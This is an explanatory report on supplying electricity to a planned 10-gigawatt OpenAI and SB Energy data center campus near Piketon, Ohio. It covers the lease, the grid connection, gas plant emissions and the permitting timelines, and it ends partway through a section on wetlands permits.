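# Powering the 10-gigawatt OpenAI and SB Energy campus in southern Ohio

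## What OpenAI leased and how much electricity it needs

The PORTS-Pike campus is a planned data center complex in and around a former uranium enrichment plant near the village of Piketon in Pike County, southern Ohio. The developer is SB Energy, a California company that builds power plants and data centers and is majority-owned by the Japanese technology group SoftBank. On 17 August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The whole campus would need about 10 gigawatts, and most of the power plants and lines that would supply it have not been built.

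### The agreement of 17 August 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced that SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and OpenAI will be its tenant. Construction should take six years, through 2032, with the first 800 megawatts (0.8 gigawatts) ready in 2028. OpenAI will pay rent only as finished capacity becomes available, so a delay would cost SB Energy income and leave OpenAI short of computing power. OpenAI said that development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

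The third party is NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. In the companies' joint release, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would be the campus's only supplier of computing equipment, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and guarantee part of the payments on roughly the first half of the buildings.

SB Energy is providing what the industry calls "land, power and shell," meaning the plot, the electrical connection and the building, without the computers. OpenAI wrote that SB Energy will build and operate the data center, while NVIDIA's post *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says OpenAI will build and operate the "AI factory" on the same site. Both can be true if "data center" means the building and "AI factory" means the machines inside it. The machines will go out of date long before the building does, and NVIDIA expects several rounds of replacement over the 20 years, with about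 1.5 million processors per round in the first part of the campus alone.

Local reporter Jason Salley read SB Energy's registration statement, the disclosure document a company files with US securities regulators before selling shares to the public. He reported in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (2026) that the campus consists of 17 contracted buildings, each with its own lease to an OpenAI affiliate. Baxtel's trade directory entry *SB Energy* describes the leases as "triple-net", which means the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. The "8 gigawatts" is therefore a total across 17 separate contracts, and SB Energy could have a working campus with a paying tenant even if it delivered only some of the buildings.

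Pike County's officials have planned for that possibility. In a term sheet dated 18 November, Pike County (2026) listed "up to seventeen" buildings. It set most of the payments that replace property tax at a fixed sum per building per year, which SB Energy would owe only for buildings it completes.

SB Energy's promise to own and operate covers only the data center. Latitude Media (2026), an energy trade publication, quoted the company as saying in the same filing that "we do not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities". A separate SoftBank affiliate is developing those. OpenAI's landlord therefore controls the buildings, while other parties control most of the generation the buildings need to run.

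OpenAI and NVIDIA both give the term of the lease as 20 years, as does *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), from SB Energy's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, from the news site Axios, gives it as 10 years, but this appears to be a mistake.

### From a trade deal to a lease

OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in the developer, SB Energy, in January 2026, before OpenAI had a lease, according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy*. OpenAI also picked the company to build a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Milam County, Texas.

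Plans for the Ohio power plant came before those for the data center. SB Energy announced 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in February, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). The US government presented the plant, which Japan is to fund, as part of the two countries' trade and investment agreement.

The Department of Energy publicly announced the campus on 20 March. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) described 10 gigawatts of new generation, 9.2 of them from gas, to serve a "10 GW data center development" at the former enrichment plant. The department did not name a tenant. Cabinet members and executives broke ground the same day.

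On 27 May, SB Energy then applied for a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which rules on construction in streams and wetlands. On 16 June, the federal Permitting Council announced in *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) that it had added the project to FAST-41, a program under which agencies commit to a public timetable for their reviews. FAST-41 coordinates the permits but does not replace any of them.

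The August lease followed weeks of negotiations, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. Two weeks later, on 1 September, SB Energy filed to sell shares to the public. In Renaissance Capital's profile of the offering, *SB Energy*, the company classifies 8.0 gigawatts, the whole Ohio campus, as "contracted but not yet under construction".

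The county commissioners approved the nonbinding term sheet on 18 November, the same day negotiators finished it (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). A day earlier, an SB Energy spokesperson told the public broadcaster WOUB that grading was beginning on a limited area and that construction of the first 800-megawatt phase should start before the end of the year (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*).

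### The site

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant is a couple of miles south of Piketon. For decades it enriched uranium, first for the US military and later also for commercial reactors. The Department of Energy still owns the land and is cleaning up radioactive and other contamination. In March officials presented the data center as a new use for the property. According to the department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026), an initial phase would occupy 189 acres of the site under a lease to SB Energy.

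Most of the campus will stand outside the Energy Department's property. In its notice to the Permitting Council, *Portsmouth Data Center*, SB Energy placed a 10-gigawatt complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site and asked for no help with Energy Department permits. Reporters in the county noticed the shift to private land in June, when *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) described a state permit application for private parcels. At the time of the lease, it was still unclear which land OpenAI's buildings would occupy, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). Two weeks later, by Salley's account, SB Energy told investors in its registration statement that it expects a substantial majority of the buildings to go up outside the Energy Department's property.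 The trade press still sometimes describes the campus as a project "on federal land", which is wrong for most of it.

The amount of private land the campus will cover is less certain because the boundaries keep changing. SB Energy's filings with the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency at first covered more than 1,000 acres and now cover fewer than 500. The area shrank partly because of a cultural site, which neither the company nor the Corps has described. SB Energy also told Forster that it wanted the parcels to adjoin the rest of the development. In November, the federal Permitting Dashboard's page *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) showed about 1,300 acres and two data center buildings, with a decision due by 29 January 2027. In state records from September and October, Salley found six large buildings near one road and a separate computing proposal along another.

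These counts do not add up to one plan, and probably weren't meant to. An acreage can refer to land that a company controls, land that it will disturb, or land in one of several applications. SB Energy told Forster that "not all projects are in this permit application" and that the goal is still 10 gigawatts in several standalone projects. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the federal permit due in January covers two of the 17 buildings, according to the dashboard's description. The others will need their own approvals unless they are built on land with no streams or wetlands in the way.

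### Ten, eight, five and 4.25 gigawatts

Reports give the size of the deal as 10, 8, 5 or 4.25 gigawatts. All four figures are defensible because they refer to different parts of the campus and to electricity measured at two different points.

OpenAI leased 8,024 megawatts of IT load, according to the registration statement. IT load is the power that the computing equipment itself uses, and the companies mark it by writing "IT-GW" or "GW-IT". A first group of nine buildings accounts for 4,248 megawatts and a second group of eight for 3,776. Both groups average 472 megawatts per building, so SB Energy apparently plans to build one standard design 17 times. NVIDIA's figures of 4.25 gigawatts for 1.5 million processors work out to about 2.8 kilowatts per processor, including its share of networking and other hardware.

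A data center needs more power than its computers use, because fans, pumps and chillers run to remove heat, and transformers and power supplies lose some electricity as heat. SB Energy has a much smaller data center under way in Austin, Texas. The law firm Milbank (2026) put its utility capacity at 70 megawatts and its IT capacity at 50 megawatts, a ratio of 1.4.

For the Ohio campus NVIDIA stated the relation directly. SB Energy and SoftBank are to build at least 10 gigawatts of generation, "which results in 8 IT-GW". Dividing 10 by 8.024 gives a ratio of about 1.25, and the same ratio can be applied to each part of the campus:

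| Part of the campus | IT load | Generation at a ratio of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One building | 472 MW | about 0.6 GW |
| First nine buildings | 4,248 MW | about 5.3 GW |
| Other eight buildings | 3,776 MW | about 4.7 GW |
| All 17 buildings | 8,024 MW | 10 GW |

The second row explains why one figure differs from the others. Kanchwala, following the *Wall Street Journal*, gave the size of the first phase as "around 5 gigawatts of power", while NVIDIA gave 4.25. Both figures describe the same nine buildings, but the *Journal*'s counts power at the power plant and NVIDIA's counts power at the computers. People also make the figures harder to compare when they leave out "IT". NVIDIA left it out in its own post, which gives the first phase as "4.25 gigawatts" in one paragraph and "approximately 4" in another.

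The ratio of 1.25 may not reflect how much power the campus will actually draw, though, because it compares planned generation with planned computing, and nobody has measured a finished building. Engineers measure this overhead as power usage effectiveness, the total power entering a data center divided by the power that reaches the computers. Baxtel lists a value of 1.04 for this campus. If that is right, all 17 buildings at full load would draw about 8.3 gigawatts, leaving 1.7 gigawatts in reserve for breakdowns, hot days and line losses. If the true value at the summer peak is closer to 1.25, the 10 gigawatts include no reserve.

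The second reading looks safer for planning. A figure of 1.04 would be very low for a hot afternoon in southern Ohio, especially with the closed-loop, air-cooled systems OpenAI has promised, which save water but generally use more electricity than cooling towers. SB Energy, its lawyers and the Department of Energy also all use "10 GW" for the data center as well as for the power plants.

The 10 gigawatts of generation appear to be nameplate capacity, the most that the plants can produce under their rated conditions. Real plants produce less than that for part of every year because they stop for maintenance, break down, and, if they use gas turbines, lose output in summer, when warm air is thinner and less of it passes through the machine. Ten gigawatts of nameplate capacity therefore cannot supply a steady 10-gigawatt load without help from other plants on the grid. In March, the Department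 of Energy attributed 9.2 of the 10 gigawatts to gas but did not identify the source of the other 0.8.

### Seven million homes

Kanchwala also repeated the claim that the site would generate enough energy for seven million homes. Checking it requires converting the campus's power, a rate measured in watts, into the energy it would use over a year. Energy is power multiplied by time, and electricity bills list it in kilowatt-hours. A 1-kilowatt heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a campus that drew 10 gigawatts around the clock would use 87,600 gigawatt-hours a year, or 87.6 terawatt-hours.

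Ten gigawatts spread over seven million homes is an average of 1.43 kilowatts per home, or about 12,500 kilowatt-hours a year. The average American residential customer used less than that in 2022, 10,791 kilowatt-hours or 1.23 kilowatts, according to the federal Energy Information Administration, and the average changes by only a few percent from year to year. On that basis, a campus running at full power would use as much electricity as about 8.1 million homes, so "seven million" is an understatement.

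Seven million average homes use about 75.5 terawatt-hours a year, a constant draw of 8.6 gigawatts. This is quite a sensible guess at what the finished campus would consume on average, since the equipment will not all run at its limit at once and cooling takes less power in winter.

It is probably a coincidence. Energy Connects, carrying a Bloomberg story, used the rule of thumb that one gigawatt supplies roughly 750,000 US homes. At that rate, the 9.2 gigawatts of planned gas generation would supply 6.9 million homes. The comparison is therefore most likely based on the size of the gas program, not on an estimate of the data center's consumption.

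Whichever estimate is used, it exceeds the number of households in Ohio, which is roughly five million. The comparison also understates the campus's burden on the grid in one respect. Homes use little power at night and a great deal on hot evenings, so a grid that serves them has spare capacity for most of the day. A data center draws nearly the same amount around the clock, and its demand adds to everyone else's when the grid is busiest on summer evenings.

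### The grid and the bodies that run it

Electricity leaves power plants on high-voltage transmission lines, which hang from tall steel towers, and reaches ordinary customers on lower-voltage distribution lines, which run on poles along the street. Substations step the voltage down between the two. Doubling a line's voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts the heat lost in the wires to a quarter because the loss depends on the square of the current. A single PORTS-Pike building would need about 0.6 gigawatts, far more than distribution lines can handle, so the campus has to connect directly to the transmission system.

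American Electric Power owns most of that system in Pike County, and its subsidiary AEP Ohio is the utility for the site. Ohio has separated the business of producing electricity from that of delivering it, so AEP Ohio can build the lines and substations, but the power has to come from other companies' plants.

Some data center developers avoid most of this by putting a power plant "behind the meter", where it supplies the customer directly and little or no power travels over the public grid. In Pike County, however, the Department of Energy has described the new generation as connecting to the local grid, and OpenAI expects everything after the first phase to depend on new grid-connected plants. The gas plants would sell into the regional system, and the campus would draw from it. If a turbine trips, the computers could keep running on power from other plants, possibly hundreds of miles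 away, but the campus's demand would also contribute to any regional shortage.

PJM operates the grid and the wholesale power market for 13 states, including Ohio, and Washington, DC. It owns no power plants or power lines. It decides minute by minute which plants run, studies how each new plant would affect the network before the plant may connect, and plans the major transmission lines its region needs.

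The Ohio Power Siting Board must certify any power plant of 50 megawatts or more, and any major transmission line, before construction starts. The board considers the need for the project, its route or location, and its effects on the surroundings. A gas plant for the campus needs both the board's certificate and PJM's approval to connect to the PJM grid, and neither approval guarantees the other.

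## The first 800 megawatts from the existing grid

OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts of the 10-gigawatt campus in 2028, "largely using existing AEP infrastructure". Few rural counties have power lines that could carry that much, but Pike County does because the federal government enriched uranium there for decades, which took an enormous amount of electricity.

### Power for the uranium plant

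The Portsmouth plant enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, each of which let through slightly more of the lighter isotope that reactors and weapons need. The gain per barrier was tiny, so the compressors had to run day and night. For the grid, the plant was much like a data center, a very large load that hardly changed from hour to hour.

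Local utilities had far too little power for it. In its supply contract of 15 October 1952, the government said it would need electricity "in a large amount which is not now available". Two weeks earlier, a group of utilities had founded the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) to serve this one customer.

According to OVEC, its two coal-fired stations, Kyger Creek at Cheshire, Ohio, and Clifty Creek at Madison, Indiana, started up in 1955. They have nameplate capacities of 1,086 and 1,304 megawatts, and were the largest power plants private industry had built at the time. A 345-kilovolt network with 705 circuit miles of lines connects the two stations to each other and to neighboring utilities.

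The uranium plant's peak demand was probably around 2 gigawatts, since OVEC's stations could produce 2.39 gigawatts and it would have held back part of that for breakdowns and maintenance. The first phase of the data center would need less than half of the uranium plant's peak, and the finished campus would need about five times that peak.

Enrichment ended in 2001. The Department of Energy had already given notice to cancel the power contract, which ended on 30 April 2003, but the coal stations stayed open. OVEC's sponsoring utilities now take all of the stations' output under an agreement that lasts until June 2040. American Electric Power's companies have the largest share, about 43 percent.

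### What enrichment left behind

The Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (SODI), a local group that promotes new uses for the site, described the remaining equipment in *PORTS Site Assets Electric Grid* (2019). AEP's Don Marquis substation stands in the northwest of the property, where 765-kilovolt and 345-kilovolt lines meet. SODI put the combined design capacity of those lines at 8,000 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 8 gigawatts. The Department of Energy's own switchyard, X-530, receives five 345-kilovolt lines with a combined design capacity of 4,860 megawatts.

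The five lines could carry 4,860 megawatts if all of them ran at their limits. Grid operators don't allow that, because when one line fails the others have to take over its share at once. High-voltage lines also carry power passing through to other places. These figures therefore don't show how much capacity is available for new customers.

SB Energy makes a more modest claim in its registration statement, quoted in *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The company says the campus is "on the site of a retired large industrial load" and that the lines there have capacity available "in part because of the retirement".

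The old X-530 switchyard would be of little use to OpenAI. SODI counts 24 feeders of about 12 megawatts each running from it into the former plant. Together they could deliver 288 megawatts, about half of what a single data center building might draw. AEP's plan for the first phase bypasses X-530 and starts from Don Marquis.

### The new station at Monza

AEP presented that plan to a PJM planning committee on 7 April. According to the slides, PJM's *AEP Supplemental Projects* (2026), an unnamed customer has asked for "800 MW of new demand near Piketon, OH" from December 2027. The customer is almost certainly SB Energy, because the size and location match and Baxtel lists the new station, Monza, as part of the campus's grid connection.

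Power would leave Don Marquis through four new circuit breakers and travel 1.8 miles over two new 345-kilovolt lines to Monza. Two more lines, each 0.2 miles long, would carry it to the customer's site. Monza would have six breakers arranged in a ring, so that crews could disconnect any one line without cutting off the rest. It would also have a STATCOM, a bank of power electronics that steadies the voltage. This is useful because a large computing load can jump or drop within seconds.

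AEP estimated the cost at $156.6 million, including $131.5 million for the Monza station and $15 million for the two lines from Don Marquis. The 765-kilovolt lines planned for the later phases would cost $4.2 billion.

The best evidence for OpenAI's word "largely" is the small scope of the work. AEP proposes no new line beyond Don Marquis and no new transformer there, so its engineers evidently think the existing network can carry another 800 megawatts as far as Piketon. Other customers in the same presentation asked for 415 megawatts in Johnstown, 429 in New Albany and 787 in Sunbury, all from June 2030. The Piketon customer asked for more power than any of them, and two and a half years sooner.

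Having two lines protects the campus against the loss of one. At 345 kilovolts, 800 megawatts is a current of about 1,340 amperes, and AEP has specified breakers rated at 5,000, so the switching equipment could easily pass the whole load through one line. Both lines start at the Don Marquis substation, though, so a serious failure there could cut off the campus entirely. AEP plans several sources of supply for the full campus so that the grid keeps running if one line has an outage, as AEP Ohio explains on its page *Piketon Area Improvements Project*.

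In April the project's status was still "scoping", with completion due on 31 December 2027. That left less than 21 months to finish the design, order the equipment and build the station. AEP also had to show that its solution would not harm the rest of the grid before PJM could add it to the regional plan. Since Monza would deliver power at 345 kilovolts, SB Energy will presumably have to buy its own transformers to lower the voltage for the buildings. In its registration statement, the company lists long waits for power equipment among the risks to its growth, Latitude Media noted.

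### How many buildings 800 megawatts can run

The 800 megawatts is very probably the total draw from the grid, including cooling and losses. OpenAI's leased capacity is measured in IT load, but OpenAI did not describe the 800 megawatts that way. AEP's slides show that the customer requested exactly 800 megawatts, and a utility sizes a connection by the most power a customer will take from the grid.

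The 800 megawatts from the grid would support 640 megawatts of computing at the campus-wide ratio of 1.25 between generation and IT load. At the 1.04 ratio that Baxtel lists, which is a very low overhead, they would support about 770 megawatts.

Neither amount matches a whole number of buildings. Each building has about 472 megawatts of IT load and would draw 490 to 590 megawatts from the grid. The first phase could run one building at full power and a second building at between one-third and two-thirds of full power. Running both at full power would take 980 to 1,180 megawatts, more than the connection AEP has planned. Even if the 800 megawatts referred to IT load, they would fill only 1.7 buildings.

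The most plausible reading is two buildings, with the second partly empty until more power arrives. The federal Permitting Dashboard also describes two buildings, and satellite images that Cape Fear Advisors examined show cleared land near the first two building footprints.

The location of those two buildings is less certain. Baxtel reports that an SB Energy subsidiary leased the Energy Department's 189 acres in February for the first building, but the two buildings on the dashboard are on private land. SB Energy may have moved the first phase, or it may be preparing several buildings at once and leaving open which gets power first. The company's public descriptions of the phase give its megawatts but don't identify its buildings.

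### Power in 2028 or in 2029

On 20 March, the day of the groundbreaking, AEP Ohio (2026) announced the new 765-kilovolt lines and said it "expects power to begin flowing to the site in 2029". That makes sense as a date for those lines, since AEP's project timeline for the first of them, from its Gavin substation to the campus, also runs through 2029. The announcement therefore does not necessarily rule out OpenAI's date of 2028.

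The order of events supports this explanation. AEP presented the request for 800 megawatts by December 2027 to PJM on 3 February, more than six weeks before the groundbreaking, so it already knew that a customer near Piketon wanted power well before 2029. Less than three weeks after the announcement, it returned to PJM with a plan to meet the customer's date.

The 2028 date depends on Monza and its short 345-kilovolt lines. The 765-kilovolt connection that the rest of the campus needs is scheduled for 2029. If Monza opens on time but the 765-kilovolt connection is late, OpenAI could still use its first 800 megawatts but would have to wait for most of the rest.

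OpenAI, the tenant, expects the first 800 megawatts "in 2028". But SB Energy, the landlord, told Forster that capacity should come online "in phases beginning in 2028", which would allow part of the 800 to arrive in 2029.

### Which power plants would supply it

Monza would connect the campus to the grid but would not add any generation. Until new plants open, the electricity would have to come from plants already running in PJM's territory and from imports.

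The campus would draw this power from the regional grid rather than from any particular plant. When the computers switch on, demand across the region rises, and PJM calls for more output from the available plants that can provide it most cheaply without overloading a line. Nuclear plants already run close to full output whenever they can, and the weather limits wind and solar output. In most hours, the extra power would therefore come from gas and coal plants that had been running below their limits.

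OVEC's old stations could be among them. Kyger Creek still produces about 5.2 terawatt-hours a year, according to GridInfo's *Kyger Creek*. An 800-megawatt load running around the clock would use 7 terawatt-hours a year, more than the station produces. OVEC's sponsors are entitled to all of the station's output, so the campus has no special claim on the plant that the utilities built for its predecessor. If Kyger Creek generates more because of OpenAI's demand, other customers' plants will have set the price at which it does so.

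New power generation might arrive soon after the first computers. The developer of the first gas plant plans to start construction in early 2027 and open it in stages from the third quarter of 2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. Any delay would make the first phase rely longer on existing plants, in a region where power supply is already tight.

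Temporary generators on the site could avoid that dependence, but neither OpenAI nor SB Energy has announced any for the first phase. Other developers in Ohio have chosen to generate their own power. New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio* describes an 800-megawatt behind-the-meter gas plant that PowerConneX wants to build in Pickaway County for a data center next door. The plan at Piketon is to draw the same amount from the public grid. The buildings will presumably have emergency generators, as large data centers usually do, but operators keep those for outages, not everyday supply.

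### Construction by December 2026

SB Energy has fallen behind its early schedule. In a Department of Energy video, its co-chief executive said the company would "go vertical on the first data center this summer", meaning it would start putting up steel and walls. He also said AEP's upgrades should bring power online just ahead of each new building.

That did not happen over the summer. In satellite images taken between 27 October and 10 November, Cape Fear Advisors found cleared ground but no foundations. By mid-November, SB Energy's target for starting construction had slipped to the end of the year. In early December, public evidence still suggested that the site was being prepared and that no data center building was under construction.

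Permitting has caused at least some of the delay. In July, Ohio's environmental regulator found the company's application for a state water-quality certificate incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives, according to Data Center Frontier. The Army Corps of Engineers then postponed its decision to January because SB Energy had redrawn the project area. For now, the company is grading only where it has the necessary permits and would not disturb streams or wetlands. Salley found an approved authorization for construction stormwater in the state's records, but nothing showing that full-scale building had begun.

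If SB Energy starts in December, it will have between one and two years to finish enough of the first building for OpenAI to move in during 2028. AEP has until the end of 2027 to complete Monza, so the station could well be ready before the data center can connect to it.

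## The first gas plant: PORTS Energy Center

The first new power supply for the campus would come from the PORTS Energy Center, a gas-fired plant that Portsmouth Gas DevCo wants to start building in early 2027. The plant accounts for less than a quarter of the 9.2-gigawatt gas program, but it is the part that has reached a siting hearing.

### Size, site and grid connection

Soon after the August lease, Data Center Frontier described a plant of "up to approximately 2 GW". Salley later found a figure of up to 1.77 gigawatts in Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) records from September and October. In November, Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) put the plant at 1.7 gigawatts. Oil & Gas Watch is a news service of the Environmental Integrity Project, an environmental group.

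The 1.77-gigawatt figure is the best of these because it is the most exact and comes from regulatory filings. The 1.7 is probably the same number with the last digit dropped, and the 2 looks like a round upper limit. If one data center building draws about 590 megawatts, 1.77 gigawatts would run three of the 17 buildings with nothing left over for breakdowns, though the close match may be a coincidence.

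The plant will probably stand on private land. SB Energy's *Application for Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026), filed with the state in May, places data centers and "gas generation power plants" together on about 1,016 private acres, with an address on Bobo Road in Seal Township. A spokesman for the Ohio Power Siting Board told New Project Media that there is consensus at the board that its authority also applies on federal land, so building there would not spare the developer a state review.

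The Ohio EPA records also list substations and high-voltage transmission connections, which fits the Energy Department's description of generation that feeds the local grid. By contrast, two other Ohio gas plants will each supply only the data center next door and have no connection to the grid, according to a state press release carried in Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026).

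### Simple-cycle and combined-cycle turbines

The plan calls for both simple-cycle and combined-cycle turbines, according to Data Center Frontier, which does not give the number of each. The mix affects how soon the plant can open and how much it will pollute.

A simple-cycle plant works like a jet engine on a concrete foundation:

1. A compressor draws in air and squeezes it to roughly 20 times normal pressure.
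2. Burners mix the air with natural gas and ignite it, heating the mixture to around 1,500 degrees Celsius.
3. The hot gas expands through a turbine and spins it. More than half of the turbine's power goes back into driving the compressor, and the rest turns a generator.
4. The exhaust leaves through a stack at about 600 degrees, taking some 60 percent of the fuel's energy with it.

A combined-cycle plant recovers part of that lost energy. The exhaust heats water in a boiler to make steam, which drives a second turbine. This turbine either has its own generator or shares a shaft with the gas turbine. A condenser then turns the steam back into water so it can be reused. If a gas turbine converts 40 of every 100 units of fuel energy into electricity, the steam turbine can add about 20 more without burning extra gas.

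PORTSfuture (2019), an Ohio University project on reusing the enrichment site, estimated the fuel use of a combined-cycle plant in the area, assuming 6,500 kilojoules of gas per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so the plant would be 55 percent efficient, compared with more than 60 percent for the newest large plants.

The table gives typical ranges and uses turbine makers' usual measure of efficiency. Tons are short tons of 2,000 pounds, the usual unit in American air permits.

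| | Simple cycle | Combined cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 35 to 43% | 55 to 63% |
| Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour | 0.52 to 0.64 tons | 0.35 to 0.40 tons |
| Yearly emissions of 1.77 GW at constant full output | 8.0 to 9.9 million tons | 5.5 to 6.3 million tons |
| Usual construction time | 1.5 to 2 years | 3 to 4 years |

A simple-cycle plant is quicker to build because it has no boilers, steam piping, steam turbine or condenser. Manufacturers deliver the gas turbine largely assembled, while crews must assemble much of the steam equipment on site. A developer can therefore install the gas turbines first, sell power from them, and add the steam equipment later if the original layout leaves room for it. Until the steam turbines are running, the plant burns about 50% more gas per megawatt-hour than it will with them.

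Simple-cycle turbines are an unusual choice for a data center. Utilities mostly use them as peakers, which run for a few hours when demand is highest and starting quickly matters more than efficiency. Combined-cycle plants, which are more efficient, would normally supply a load as constant as the campus's.

### What the emissions imply about the turbines

The first plant could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch. That figure probably assumes full output all year, because regulators generally ask applicants for the most a plant could emit. At full output, the 1.77-gigawatt plant would produce 15.5 million megawatt-hours a year and emit about 0.58 tons per megawatt-hour.

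Natural gas releases about 0.22 tons of carbon dioxide for every megawatt-hour of heat, so emissions of 0.58 tons per megawatt-hour of electricity correspond to an efficiency of 38 percent, which is typical of simple-cycle turbines. An all-combined-cycle plant of the same size would emit about 6 million tons. Even if the plant used the least efficient simple-cycle turbines in the table, they would have to generate at least three-quarters of its electricity to bring the average up to 0.58.

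The calculation depends on the plant's size. At 2 gigawatts, the same 9 million tons would be 0.51 tons per megawatt-hour, and simple-cycle units might supply only about half of the output. Applicants also tend to calculate emissions pessimistically, allowing for frequent starts and for auxiliary equipment such as heaters and emergency engines, so the combined-cycle share could be larger than the average suggests. Still, these allowances alone are unlikely to explain the difference between 6 million tons and 9 million. The plant will most likely be mainly simple-cycle, at least when it opens.

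Adding steam turbines later would raise the plant's output but would not reduce the 9 million tons, because the gas turbines would burn as much fuel as before. If the developer converted all 1.77 gigawatts, the plant could produce roughly 2.7 gigawatts, and emissions per megawatt-hour would fall to about 0.39 tons.

Actual emissions will probably be well below the maximum. A simple-cycle plant has high fuel costs, so it would often stand idle while PJM called on more efficient plants. Simple-cycle plants in the United States typically run less than a fifth of the time. At one-fifth of full output, the PORTS Energy Center would emit about 1.8 million tons a year. But the campus would still use just as much electricity, and other plants would burn fuel to supply the rest. A tight regional market would also lead PJM to call on the new turbines more often than a typical peaker.

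Oil & Gas Watch also expects nearly 2,400 tons a year of "criteria" pollutants, which are common air pollutants with federal health-based limits, such as those that form smog and soot. That is only about 0.3 pounds per megawatt-hour, but unlike carbon dioxide, these pollutants directly harm people who live nearby. Nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog, form when the flame is hot enough for nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine. Operators can remove most of them by injecting ammonia into the exhaust ahead of a catalyst. This is somewhat harder in a simple-cycle plant, where the exhaust is often too hot for ordinary catalysts until fans mix in cooler air.

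### Opening in the third quarter of 2028

Portsmouth Gas DevCo plans to start construction in the first quarter of 2027 and reach first commercial operation in the third quarter of 2028. About a year and a half is a reasonable time to build simple-cycle turbines but much too short for a combined-cycle plant.

Competitive Power Ventures, an experienced developer, plans to build a 1,450-megawatt combined-cycle plant in Fayette County, Ohio. The company expects construction to take about three and a half years, from the second quarter of 2028 to the fourth quarter of 2031, New Project Media reported. The Guernsey Power Station, a combined-cycle plant of about 1.8 gigawatts in eastern Ohio, took roughly as long, from 2019 to 2023. At that pace, a combined-cycle plant begun at Piketon in early 2027 would open in the second half of 2030. The Piketon developer's promise of "phased" operation makes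 sense if simple-cycle units start in 2028 and the steam equipment follows around 2030.

Getting the turbines may be harder than installing them. By 2025, demand from data centers and utilities had filled much of the manufacturers' capacity for large gas turbines for several years ahead, so a developer without a reservation could not expect delivery in time for 2028. SB Energy's co-chief executive, Rich Hossfield, said in the spring that the company had reserved delivery slots. The schedule is plausible only if enough of those slots fall in 2027 or early 2028 and SB Energy assigns them to this plant. Hossfield also said that construction of the first power plants would begin in 2026, so the start is already at least a few months late.

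### The siting certificate and the air permit

Portsmouth Gas DevCo needs a certificate from the Ohio Power Siting Board. Its application must summarize its environmental studies and explain why the plant is needed and why the site is the best one, under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4906.06 Certificate application* (2025). The board had not received an application in the spring, but by mid-November it had scheduled a public hearing for 10 December at Piketon High School, according to WKKJ's *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County* (2026).

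The rest of the review may take about four months, judging by the two plants that will supply only their own data centers. The board announced local hearings for those plants in July, in a notice carried by Farm and Dairy's *OPSB schedules local hearings for 2 proposed natural gas plants*, and approved both on 19 November. At that pace, the PORTS Energy Center would get its certificate around mid-March 2027, a couple of weeks before the end of the quarter in which construction should start. It could easily take longer, because it is larger than either of those plants, which have capacities of 800 and 1,350 megawatts, and the board must also review its grid connection.

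A certificate would not guarantee that the plant gets built. The Ohio Power Siting Board extended the certificate for a 955-megawatt combined-cycle plant by a year because its new owner was still completing development work (*OPSB extends certificate for Lucas County natural gas-fired power plant*, 2025).

Ohio EPA issues the air permit. A gas plant must have a "permit-to-install" before construction can begin, as the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Permit Hearing Broadens Ohio Data Center Debate* (2026) explained about another data center plant. Because the PORTS Energy Center would emit nearly 2,400 tons of criteria pollutants, it would almost certainly count as a major new source under the federal Clean Air Act. The developer would then have to use the best available pollution controls and model the plant's effect on the surrounding air. Under the act, regulators have up to a year to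 decide once they have a complete application.

Oil & Gas Watch wrote on 19 November that Ohio regulators were considering the proposal, and there was no public sign by early December that Ohio EPA had granted the permit. If the developer filed in September or October, the one-year limit would expire in autumn 2027. States often decide sooner, and a start in the first quarter depends on Ohio doing so.

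The Siting Board doesn't necessarily wait for Ohio EPA's decision. Ohio EPA held a hearing in Millersport on a proposed data center power plant on 10 November (Miller, 2026, *Millersport area residents tell the EPA to reject application*). Nine days later, the Siting Board approved what appears to be the same plant. The Piketon developer needs both a Siting Board certificate and an Ohio EPA air permit, and the certificate could also come well before the permit there.

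### Wetlands and water

The Army Corps of Engineers cannot issue its wetlands permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act until Ohio EPA either certifies under section 401 that the work will meet state water-quality standards or waives certification.

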